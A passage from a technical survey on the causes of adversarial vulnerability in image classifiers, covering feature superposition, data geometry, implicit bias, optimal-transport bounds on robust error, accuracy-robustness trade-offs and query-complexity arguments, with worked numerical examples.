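Researchers also disagree about how real the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted fragile and robust features from standard and adversarially trained networks, and gave them to learners that do not use labels, such as one that fills in hidden patches of an image. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, a learner given robust features kept 79% of the accuracy it achieves with normal images, and one given fragile features kept 31%. They conclude that fragile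 features are shortcuts peculiar to training with labels. Even if they are right, the shortcuts still matter for most classifiers, because most are trained with labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set containing mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced fairly robust networks. Li, Wang and colleagues used a stronger suite of attacks and found only limited robustness, a more damaging result than their other finding. The evidence that cleaning the data is enough to make a network robust is therefore quite weak.

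### Features that share directions

A network layer outputs a list of numbers, and networks seem to represent many features as directions in the space of such lists. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature shifts the readings of others.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent evidence for four classes. Evidence for class A points right, B up, C left and D down. A's score is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B's score is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. An input with evidence 1 for A, 0.9 for B and none for C or D is classified as A. If an attacker adds 0.2 to the evidence for C, A still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.8, below B's 0.9, and the input is classified as B. With four dimensions,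 one for each class, evidence for C would not affect the choice between A and B.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task like this, where they could compute the true class after any change. The directions of successful attacks closely matched those they predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example.

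Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer near the end of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and trained them on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, so the mechanism is clearest in networks too inaccurate to be useful. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect to a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

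Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause. In their toy networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real network is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features, did better on adversarially trained networks. Less superposition would explain this result, but robust networks might instead have simpler activations. Gorton and Lewis couldn't vary superposition directly in the real network, so the experiment doesn't test whether superposition causes its vulnerability.

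Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a pattern in the data, but Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features. On their view, giving the features more room should improve robustness even if the data stay the same.

### Data near a thin surface

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A common idealisation is that they lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space, and the difference between the two dimensions is the surface's codimension. A curve in three-dimensional space, for example, has codimension 2. Training tests a network's outputs only on the surface, so the outputs just off it can be almost anything.

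*A Boundary Tilting Persepective* describes the simplest way a boundary can end up close to the data. Suppose two classes sit at a = 1 and a = −1, and another coordinate, c, varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. The score a puts the boundary at distance 1 from the data. The score a + 20c classifies the data equally well, since c contributes at most 0.2, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing c by about 0.05. The boundary has tilted until it almost lies along the data. If c correlates slightly with the class, this tilt can also reduce the training loss.

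Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress that high codimension creates many such directions. When they embedded simple shapes, such as concentric circles, in spaces of increasing dimension, the trained networks became less robust. One mechanism is that if an input coordinate is zero throughout the training data, its first-layer weights receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. With k such coordinates, the combined norm of these weights grows roughly with √k, so an attacker can cross the decision boundary with a correspondingly smaller change to those coordinates.

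Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. They also showed that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on weight size, make the networks more robust in the unused directions. Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, however, and the digits fit the theory poorly. Many of their pixels are black in nearly every image, so there should be many unused directions, yet Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to the data in only a few. The pixel limits may explain some of this, since a black pixel can only get brighter.

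Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a dimpled manifold model of training, in which the decision boundary first moves very close to the image surface, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In this model, an attack succeeds by moving an image a short way off the surface, through the bottom of the dimple. As evidence, they found that attacks confined to an estimate of the image surface needed much larger changes than ordinary attacks.

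That comparison needs a control, because confining an attacker to any small set of directions lengthens the perturbation needed. For a flat boundary and 100 randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,072, the perturbation is typically about 5.5 times as long, even without dimples. The curvature measurements do not obviously support the model either. Paiton and colleagues' measure should be positive where the boundary wraps around an image, as the inside of a dimple would, but its average near natural images tended to be negative for ordinary networks. However, they measured test images, and the model is mainly about training images. The model still seems to be a hypothesis in need of a mathematical theory, as Bell (2024) treats it in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*.

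### What gradient descent prefers

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and the implicit bias of gradient descent is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others. For the networks in this section, it favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights. This can make a network less robust, even though a large margin might be expected to make it more robust.

Suppose a training set has 100 points in 3,072 dimensions, 50 in each class, all at right angles to one another and each of length √3,072, or about 55. A two-layer network could give every point its own neuron, which stays off unless the input's projection onto that point is at least half the point's length. This network classifies every point correctly under any l2 change shorter than about 27.7. Another network could use one neuron per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's points.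 It fits the data just as well with much less total weight, but an attacker can combine small changes along the directions of all 100 points to lower one neuron's output and raise the other's. This reduces the distance from each point to the boundary to √(3,072/100), or about 5.5.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that when a network is trained on m nearly orthogonal points in d dimensions, a change of order √(d/m) to the input is enough to flip its answer, although networks robust to changes of order √d exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to data in well-separated clusters, where the trained network also generalises well, so high accuracy on new data does not show that a network is robust.

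These proofs apply to two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. ReLU neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Near-orthogonality is probably the most restrictive assumption, since real photographs are far from orthogonal to one another.

The bias also depends on the type of neuron and the training labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if each neuron raises its output to a sufficiently high power. This favours neurons that match one cluster closely over neurons that match many clusters weakly. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that ordinary neurons also give a robust classifier when trained with a separate label for each cluster. Because both changes produce robustness without changing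 the inputs, implicit bias is a different obstacle from concentration of measure, which would limit every classifier for certain data, and from computational hardness, which would limit every efficient way of learning one.

### Which attacks should transfer

The accounts differ most clearly on whether attacks should transfer between networks. Leftover random weights differ from one network to the next, so attacks that exploit them should work on only one network. Attacks on fragile features should transfer, because those features come from the data the networks share. Attacks on the solutions that Vardi and colleagues describe should also transfer, because the vulnerable direction is a combination of the training points. If superposition is the cause, attacks should transfer only when the networks arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, the transfer rate was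 5% when the input features were independent and 98% when strong correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

In Nakkiran's experiments, standard attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred between networks 52% to 82% of the time, far too often for leftover weights or overfitting specific to one network to be the whole explanation. But his specially built attacks fooled the same network and hardly transferred. A single network can evidently have both weaknesses it shares with other networks and weaknesses of its own, so an attacker could still exploit the second kind if the first were removed.

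## For which data does a robust and accurate classifier exist?

Better training can move a decision boundary away from the data only if the classes are far enough apart. For two equally common classes, an exact formula gives the lowest robust error any classifier can reach, and this error depends only on how the two classes lie relative to each other. Several well-known theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable, but only if the data is spread thinly over a high-dimensional space or the classifier already makes errors. A classifier that is both accurate and robust at small radii probably exists for photographs, though nobody has proved it.

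Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. It uses the original-label definition, since oracle agreement would make the question trivial.

### Classes more than two radii apart

If every input of class A is more than 2r from every input of class B, some classifier has zero robust error at radius r. It outputs "A" within r of any A input and "B" within r of any B input. These two regions cannot overlap, because if a point were within r of both an A input and a B input, those two inputs would be within 2r of each other.

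For a finite set of inputs and any of the usual norms, the condition is also necessary. If an A input and a B input are at most 2r apart, the attacker can move either one to their midpoint, where the classifier must give both the same label. Requiring a gap larger than r is therefore not enough. For example, with inputs at 0 and 1.5 and r = 1, the attacker cannot turn one input into the other but can move both to 0.75.

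### The exact limit when some inputs conflict

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the least possible robust error for two equally likely classes, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. The formula is

least robust error = ½ (1 − D).

D is the smallest possible share of probability in pairs of inputs more than 2r apart when all the probability in class A is matched with all the probability in class B. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies matchings that minimize quantities like this.

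A pair with zero cost is a conflict, meaning that no classifier can be both correct and robust on both of its inputs. If a share 1 − D of the pairs in a matching conflict, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least (1 − D)/2. The harder part of the proof shows that some classifier attains this bound. For finite data, this result follows from a classical theorem about matchings in graphs.

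Suppose class A has inputs at 0 and 3, class B has inputs at 1 and 5, all four are equally likely, and the radius is 0.6. Two inputs conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart, so only 0 and 1 conflict. Match each A input with a different B input, and count 0 for a pair that conflicts and 1 for a pair that doesn't. The average is lowest when 0 is matched with 1 and 3 with 5, which gives D = ½ and a lowest possible robust error of ¼. A classifier achieves this error if it answers "B" from 0.4 to 1.6 and from 4.4 to 5.6, and "A" everywhere else. It fails only on the input at 0.

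At radius 1, the inputs at 3 and 5 also conflict, so D is 0 and no classifier does better than guessing, although the same four inputs are easy to classify without an attacker. Pydi and Jog prove that D is 0 exactly when one class's distribution can be turned into the other's without moving any probability farther than 2r.

The formula allows every possible classifier, however large or slow, so it describes a limit set by the data alone. For a restricted family, such as networks of a certain size, it gives only a lower bound on the error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also starts from optimal transport, then derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

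### Data spread over a high-dimensional sphere

If inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, a linear classifier makes no mistakes. But the first coordinate of a random input has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so nearly all inputs lie very close to the equator that separates the classes. When each input is paired with its mirror image across the equator, fewer than one pair in ten million is free of conflict at radius 0.1, so the lowest possible robust error is almost ½.

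This is an effect of concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of the surface lies within a short distance of any region that covers half of it. Among such regions, a hemisphere leaves the largest share of the surface farther than r away (the isoperimetric inequality), and that share is at most about exp(−nr²/2) in n dimensions, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ in this example.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general bound in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. An input of that class is robustly right only if it lies farther than r from everything the classifier assigns elsewhere, so it must be in the small leftover region. If the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread, the classifier fails on at least

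1 − V exp(−nr²/2)

of its inputs, up to a constant. They proved a similar bound for the cube of possible pixel values.

The bound depends heavily on V being small. A class that fits into one ten-millionth of the sphere has a V of at least ten million. At radius 0.1, the formula then gives a negative number, so the bound rules out nothing.

Other theorems assume a classifier that makes some ordinary errors. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes spread evenly over two concentric spheres. The classes are separated, so a perfect and robust classifier exists. But in 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.04 of an error. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one point in a million, only roughly doubles that distance, to about 0.09.

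Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended this argument to any data distribution in which small regions grow quickly when expanded. Dohmatob (2019), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, relies on the same kind of growth within a class. Both results bound the robust error of a classifier that has some ordinary error, so they do not apply to a perfect classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the transport formula, by contrast, can give a positive lower bound on robust error even when a classifier with no ordinary error exists.

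### Data confined to a small volume

If these theorems fail for tightly packed data, we might ask whether tight packing is what makes robustness possible. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a form of it is necessary. They call a class concentrated if there is a set S with

probability of S ≥ 1 − δ and volume of S ≤ C exp(−nε).

The term "concentrated" is confusing because data spread evenly over a sphere show concentration of measure but are not concentrated in this sense. Pal and two colleagues later used the clearer term "localization".

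The theorem covers l2 changes of size ε to inputs in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class must be localized. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be, with a larger δ. The proof uses the region where the classifier gives a particular answer. Robustly correct inputs in that region lie in its core, at least ε from its edge. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. With n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

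The condition is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem also assumes that all the data lie at least ε inside the edge of the ball. A ball of radius 1 − ε has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full ball's volume, so this assumption already confines every class to a tiny share of the space. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 0.9, and a plane through the centre splits them into two classes. Each class satisfies the necessary condition at ε = 0.1. But in 3,072 dimensions nearly every input is within 0.1 of the plane, and matching mirror images again shows that the lowest possible robust error is almost ½.

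Pal and colleagues give a simpler reason why localization is not sufficient, since two classes can occupy the same small set. They therefore define a stronger property, which requires each class to have a set that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, with at most γ of the class's probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns to each class the points within ε of that class's set, except those also within ε of another class's set.

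The classifier is robust because of separation, and this proof never uses volume. The theorem is the two-radii condition with an allowance for exceptions. That allowance is not tight, since for the four inputs at 0, 3, 1 and 5, the best robust error it guarantees is ½, while the minimum is ¼.

No construction can replace 2ε with ε in general, though Pal and colleagues suspect that a better one could. A counterexample is two classes that each consist of a single point, with the points 1.5ε apart. Neither class has any probability within ε of the other, but the attacker can move both points to their midpoint, where a classifier must give them the same label.

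They also construct data on the sphere for which the impossibility theorem does not rule out a robust classifier. One class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point, concentrated towards that point so that every angle up to 0.1 is equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. V is infinite for the concentrated class, which makes the theorem's bound vacuous. If the classifier's boundary is at an angle of 0.1, an attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can cause misclassification of 10% of the concentrated class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the other. A robust classifier can therefore exist even when only one of the two classes is tightly concentrated.

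### A certificate shaped by the data

These existence proofs do not show how to find the classifier, and finding it may be computationally hard. Pal and colleagues do build one for data in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional flat subspace, a common model for photographs of one face under changing light.

Their classifier tries to rebuild an input from a few training images and then takes a vote among the labels of those images. The training images define a many-sided solid. The classifier rescales the input and finds the nearest point of the solid, and the face containing this point determines which images vote. All inputs that lead to the same face get the same answer, so the classifier is certified against any change that keeps the input within this set. In two dimensions, the solid is a polygon, and the inputs that lead to one edge form an endless strip extending outwards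 from it. An attacker can therefore move an input any distance outwards along the strip without changing the answer.

The classifier correctly labeled about 97% of handwritten digits scaled to length 1. Pal and colleagues compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10% at an l2 radius of about 0.06. When Pal and colleagues attacked the smoothed network using only changes that their own certificates cover, its accuracy fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.4.

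This shows that the new certificates cover some large changes that smoothing doesn't, but it is not a fair comparison over all changes of a given length, because the attacks stayed inside regions where the new classifier cannot fail. Smoothing also had only 100 noisy copies per image for certification, which limits its certified radius to about 1.5 times the noise level. The CIFAR-10 experiment used features from another network instead of pixels, so its certificates do not cover attacks on the network that computes the features.

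### When the attacker changes a few pixels

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, extend the theory to l0 changes. Here the attacker may alter up to ε pixels by any amount within the allowed range. The earlier proof breaks down because changing a single pixel can take an image to the edge of the input space. A concentration inequality for the cube replaces the volume argument, and the necessary condition becomes

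volume of S ≤ C exp(−ε²/n),

where C is at least 1. At practical radii this requires very little. With 784 pixels and 13 changes, the exponential is 0.81, so the condition allows a class to fill most of the cube. It becomes demanding only when the number of changed pixels is well above √n, which is 28 in this case. The sufficient condition carries over to any distance without this weakness, since it depends on separation.

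It also suggested a simple classifier, Box-NN, which covers the input space with labelled boxes. A box specifies an allowed range for every pixel, and the l0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges. Box-NN assigns each image the label of the nearest box. Let d₁ be the distance to that box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so the label cannot change while the number of altered pixels is below (d₂ − d₁)/2. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 29, the label is certified against changes to up to 13 pixels.

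The usual measure for such methods is the median certified radius, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 pixels | 22 pixels |
| Best earlier method compared | 12 pixels | 16 pixels |

Box-NN's lead on clothing is less impressive than it looks, because it was compared there only with randomized ablation, which classifies an image from random subsets of its pixels and had the lowest score on digits, at 8. Box-NN also loses some accuracy at small radii. Pal and colleagues found it hard to learn good boxes for more complicated images, so there is not yet evidence from this method that data geometry helps on photographs.

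### Are classes of photographs far enough apart?

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the transport formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, using the 3s and 7s in MNIST and the corresponding classes in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under l-infinity limits, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under l2 limits, adversarially trained networks had clearly higher robust error than the minimum given by the formula, and the gap grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST, even though the CIFAR-10 classes were farther apart and it would take a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce every classifier to guessing.

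Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances between differently labelled images in several standard datasets and found that they were more than twice the usual l-infinity attack radius. They concluded that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on such data, and that the conflict seen in practice is due to training methods. A smooth enough function can separate these images, though representing it may require a much larger network than ordinary fitting does.

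However, gaps between sampled images are rather weak evidence about all possible images. Suppose we draw 2,000 inputs from each half of the sphere discussed above. Random points in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the distance between any two inputs is close to 1.41. The formula would then give a least robust error of zero at radius 0.1, although the true value is almost ½. Pal and colleagues also warn that results for a finite dataset may not hold for the distribution it was drawn from.

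Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists for small radii, but it doesn't supply a number for the largest possible one.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use the Bayes error to estimate an upper limit on certified robust accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can reach without an attacker, and it is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. They blur the data by spreading each input's label evenly over its perturbation ball, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. They report that the best accuracy achieved by trained networks rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave little room for improvement.

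That ceiling is an estimate, not a proven limit. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the density of each class from the available images, using a method that replaces every image with a smooth bump. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more, and a dataset of this size is too small to determine the right width in 3,072 dimensions. This probably explains how a dataset whose images are all well separated can have an estimated ceiling of 67.49%.

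The blurring step, by contrast, underestimates the robust error, because it models an attacker who moves inputs at random. For the four inputs at 0, 3, 1 and 5 with radius 0.6, the Bayes error after blurring is about 4%, but the lowest possible robust error is 25%. Zhang and Sun also use a strict definition for some of their bounds, under which an input with any uncertainty about its label counts as a complete failure, even an image that is a cat with 99% probability. They acknowledge that the usual measure of certified accuracy can exceed these bounds, and give a separate formula for that measure.

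### The price in accuracy

Even when the data allow a fairly robust classifier, it may have to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features, say 1,000, each equal 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

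Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No combination of the strong and weak features achieves both the accuracy of the weak features and the robustness of the strong one. A classifier that is 99% accurate can err on at most a fifth of the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. The attacker creates the same disagreement on the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is correct. The classifier is therefore right on at most a fifth of these, which limits its robust accuracy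 to 19%.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved a related case exactly, in which the two classes are Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. For each radius, some linear classifier is optimal, but which one can depend on the radius. Suppose one feature has mean ±1, 100 others have mean ±0.1, all have independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.1.

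| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses all features) | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best under attack (uses the strong feature only) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The weak features are useful until the attacker can erase them, like the fragile features Ilyas and colleagues describe. Robustness and accuracy conflict because the attacker's norm doesn't match the shape of the data. If the attacker's ball has the same shape as the Gaussian clouds, a single classifier is optimal at every radius, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy.

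Later work on Gaussian mixtures shows that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness depends on the data. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2023) found that the loss grows as the classes become more unequal in size. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) studied inputs generated from a few hidden variables. They found that the extra error an l2 attacker causes for the ordinary optimal classifier vanishes in high dimensions, provided that the map from hidden variables to inputs stretches every direction by much more than the attack radius.

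Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, reviews these results and looks for a trade-off that does not depend on a particular model of the data. If an attacker can change a classifier's answer at some input, either the original answer or the changed one is wrong. The basic inequality is therefore that the ordinary error plus the robust error is at least the share of inputs where the answer can change. For example, a classifier whose answer can change on 30% of inputs must have a robust error of at least 15%.

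From this, Bahmani derives a necessary condition for robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. The learner must be able to choose a function whose variation over the whole dataset is large enough relative to its variation within the attacker's reach. The required ratio grows as the labels become more predictable. Two clusters separated by a wide gap easily meet the condition, since a function can be flat on each cluster and still differ between them. For data spread evenly on a high-dimensional sphere, any function that varies much overall must also vary locally almost everywhere.

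The condition is not sufficient, because the function with the large ratio may be unrelated to the labels. For instance, the data might form two distant clusters, each containing both classes side by side. The condition also holds only up to constant factors, so it gives orders of magnitude rather than a usable radius. In linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, for example, it rules out robustness to l-infinity changes much larger than 1/√n with little loss of accuracy when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

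*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) also starts from the share of inputs an attacker can flip. It assigns each input the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary, and studies how the share of vulnerable data grows as the allowed change increases. Because the theory starts from a given classifier, it describes that classifier's weaknesses but does not settle whether the data would allow a better one. It does separate whether the boundary is close to an input from whether a particular attack can find it, which attack success rates mix together.

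## How does counting queries explain adversarial vulnerability?

Even when the data allow an accurate and robust classifier, a learner still has to find it. One way to measure the difficulty is to count the queries the learner needs. For some artificial tasks, a learner that can ask only about averages needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, although it easily finds an accurate but fragile one. Only counting a learner's queries gives a reason for adversarial examples to exist. Counting the queries of an attacker or a certifier measures how hard those examples are to find or to rule out.

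| Who asks | What one query returns | What a high count means |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, about the whole distribution | the average of some function over labelled data | a robust classifier is hard to find |
| Attacker | the classifier's answer at one input | adversarial examples may exist but are hard to find |
| Certifier | the classifier's answer at one input | robustness is hard to confirm from outside |
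| Learner, near its training data | a true label, or a point where a proposed classifier is wrong | robust learning needs a lot of extra help |

### Enough data, too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known learning algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They give evidence against the data explanation and show that the computational one is possible.

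A counting argument shows that learning a robust classifier doesn't require much data. Suppose that one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers is perfectly robust. A candidate with a robust error above 1% has a probability below 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of classifying 70,000 random examples robustly. Multiplying this by the number of candidates shows that the chance of any such candidate doing so is at most about 1 in 30,000. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data required. But the learner has to check every candidate, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far too many to check.

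Robust learning can still take more data than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a task from Schmidt and colleagues with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but an l-infinity-robust one takes at least on the order of √d. Bubeck and colleagues' own bound shows that about d examples always suffice for this task, so the extra data needed is modest.

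### A task that hides its robust signal

The statistical-query model describes learners that use only the overall statistics of their data. The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within a stated error τ. For example, a query could measure how often the first pixel is bright in images of a "7". An ordinary learner can estimate the answers to T queries from roughly T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with an error of 0.01 correspond to about 10 million examples. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fit the model, but nearest-neighbour classification does not because it depends on individual examples.

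Bubeck and colleagues construct two classes that look the same to such a learner. Both follow the same bell curve in all but a few hidden directions, where their simple statistics still agree. For example, let class A take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and let class B take the value 0 two-thirds of the time and −√3 or √3 one-sixth of the time each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, like the standard bell curve, yet every value in A is at least 0.73 away from every value in B. With more values, the classes can match as many moments (averages of powers) as desired, although the gaps get narrower. The construction then blurs the values slightly.

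Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, because the gaps add up. With 100 hidden directions and gaps of 0.73, the classes are about 7.3 apart in l2 distance. A learner who does not know the directions has to find them among exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates. Each query gives a noticeably different answer for only a tiny share of these candidates, so the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

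So far, the task is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that reveals the label, say 0 for class A and 0.1 for class B. This coordinate is an extreme case of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. A linear classifier that reads it makes no mistakes, but an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than 0.1 can erase the difference, leaving the learner with only the hidden directions. An accurate linear classifier is therefore easy to learn. About d examples are enough in principle to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query learner can find it.

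### The cryptographic version

An algorithm outside the statistical-query model might still solve the task. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a different task, which is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. This task relies on a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

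Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of 1,000-bit strings that a pseudorandom generator produces from 500-bit seeds. There are only 2⁵⁰⁰ generated strings among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, so fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 bit flips of a generated one. A classifier that labels a string "generated" whenever it is within 50 flips of a generated string is therefore almost perfectly robust to 50 flips. But no efficient program can compute these labels, because such a program would break the generator.

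This first version shows only that a robust classifier can exist without being usable. Bubeck and colleagues then use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its output easy to recognise. In their example, the key is the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the factors can run the robust classifier efficiently, and the number of examples needed in principle to determine it is only proportional to the key's length. Learning it efficiently would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which states roughly that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo the large number without knowing its factors. As before, one coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy. The robust classifier here tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs, whereas the one in the hidden-direction construction tolerates only changes that are small relative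 to them.

### Do photographs hide their robust signal?

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether similar hardness holds for natural data. This question is hard even to state, because nobody agrees on how to describe the distribution of natural images.

In the artificial tasks, an efficient learner can barely beat chance once the attacker erases the revealing coordinate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the certified robust accuracy of trained networks is far above chance at small radii, so gradient descent does find a good deal of robust signal in images. Computational hardness might still explain part of the remaining gap, but better algorithms might also close it, and these theorems give no reason to prefer either possibility.

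The artificial tasks rule out a general guarantee of efficient robust learning. Robust learning requires that a robust classifier exists and that there is enough data to identify it, but learning it efficiently may still be impossible when both conditions hold. Any proof that a training method finds robust classifiers must therefore assume something more about the data.

### How many questions an attacker needs

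A black-box attacker learns about a classifier by submitting inputs, and after enough inputs it knows as much as a white-box attacker. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many inputs this takes. The attacker in the paper has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made in training. It asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier's answers, then fixes a rule that moves every possible input by at most ε.

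The rule succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with 99% probability over the random training set. The substitute attacks of Biggio and colleagues work similarly.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a lower bound. Let s be the largest probability, over training outcomes, with which any single fixed rule succeeds, and let κ be the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. Then

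q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s).

An attacker who asks q yes-or-no queries can get at most 2^q different sets of answers, and so ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Each rule works for at most a share s of training outcomes, so together the rules cover at most 2^q × s. This must be at least 1 − κ, where κ is the chance of failure the attacker accepts. If s is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and κ is 1%, the bound is log₂(0.99 × 2²⁰), or about 19.99, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

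A small s is sufficient for a high query count but not necessary. Suppose a classifier errs only at one tiny spot, which is equally likely to be any of a million spots within reach of every input. A fixed rule can cover two spots by sending half of the inputs to each, so the theorem guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 19 queries. But each query tests only one spot, so an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs about 990,000 queries.

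The theorem probably gives no useful guarantee for ordinary image networks. Nakkiran found that standard attacks often transfer between separately trained networks, so an attacker can train a substitute and use it to choose an attack rule without querying the target network. If such a rule regularly causes half of the possible errors, s is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero.

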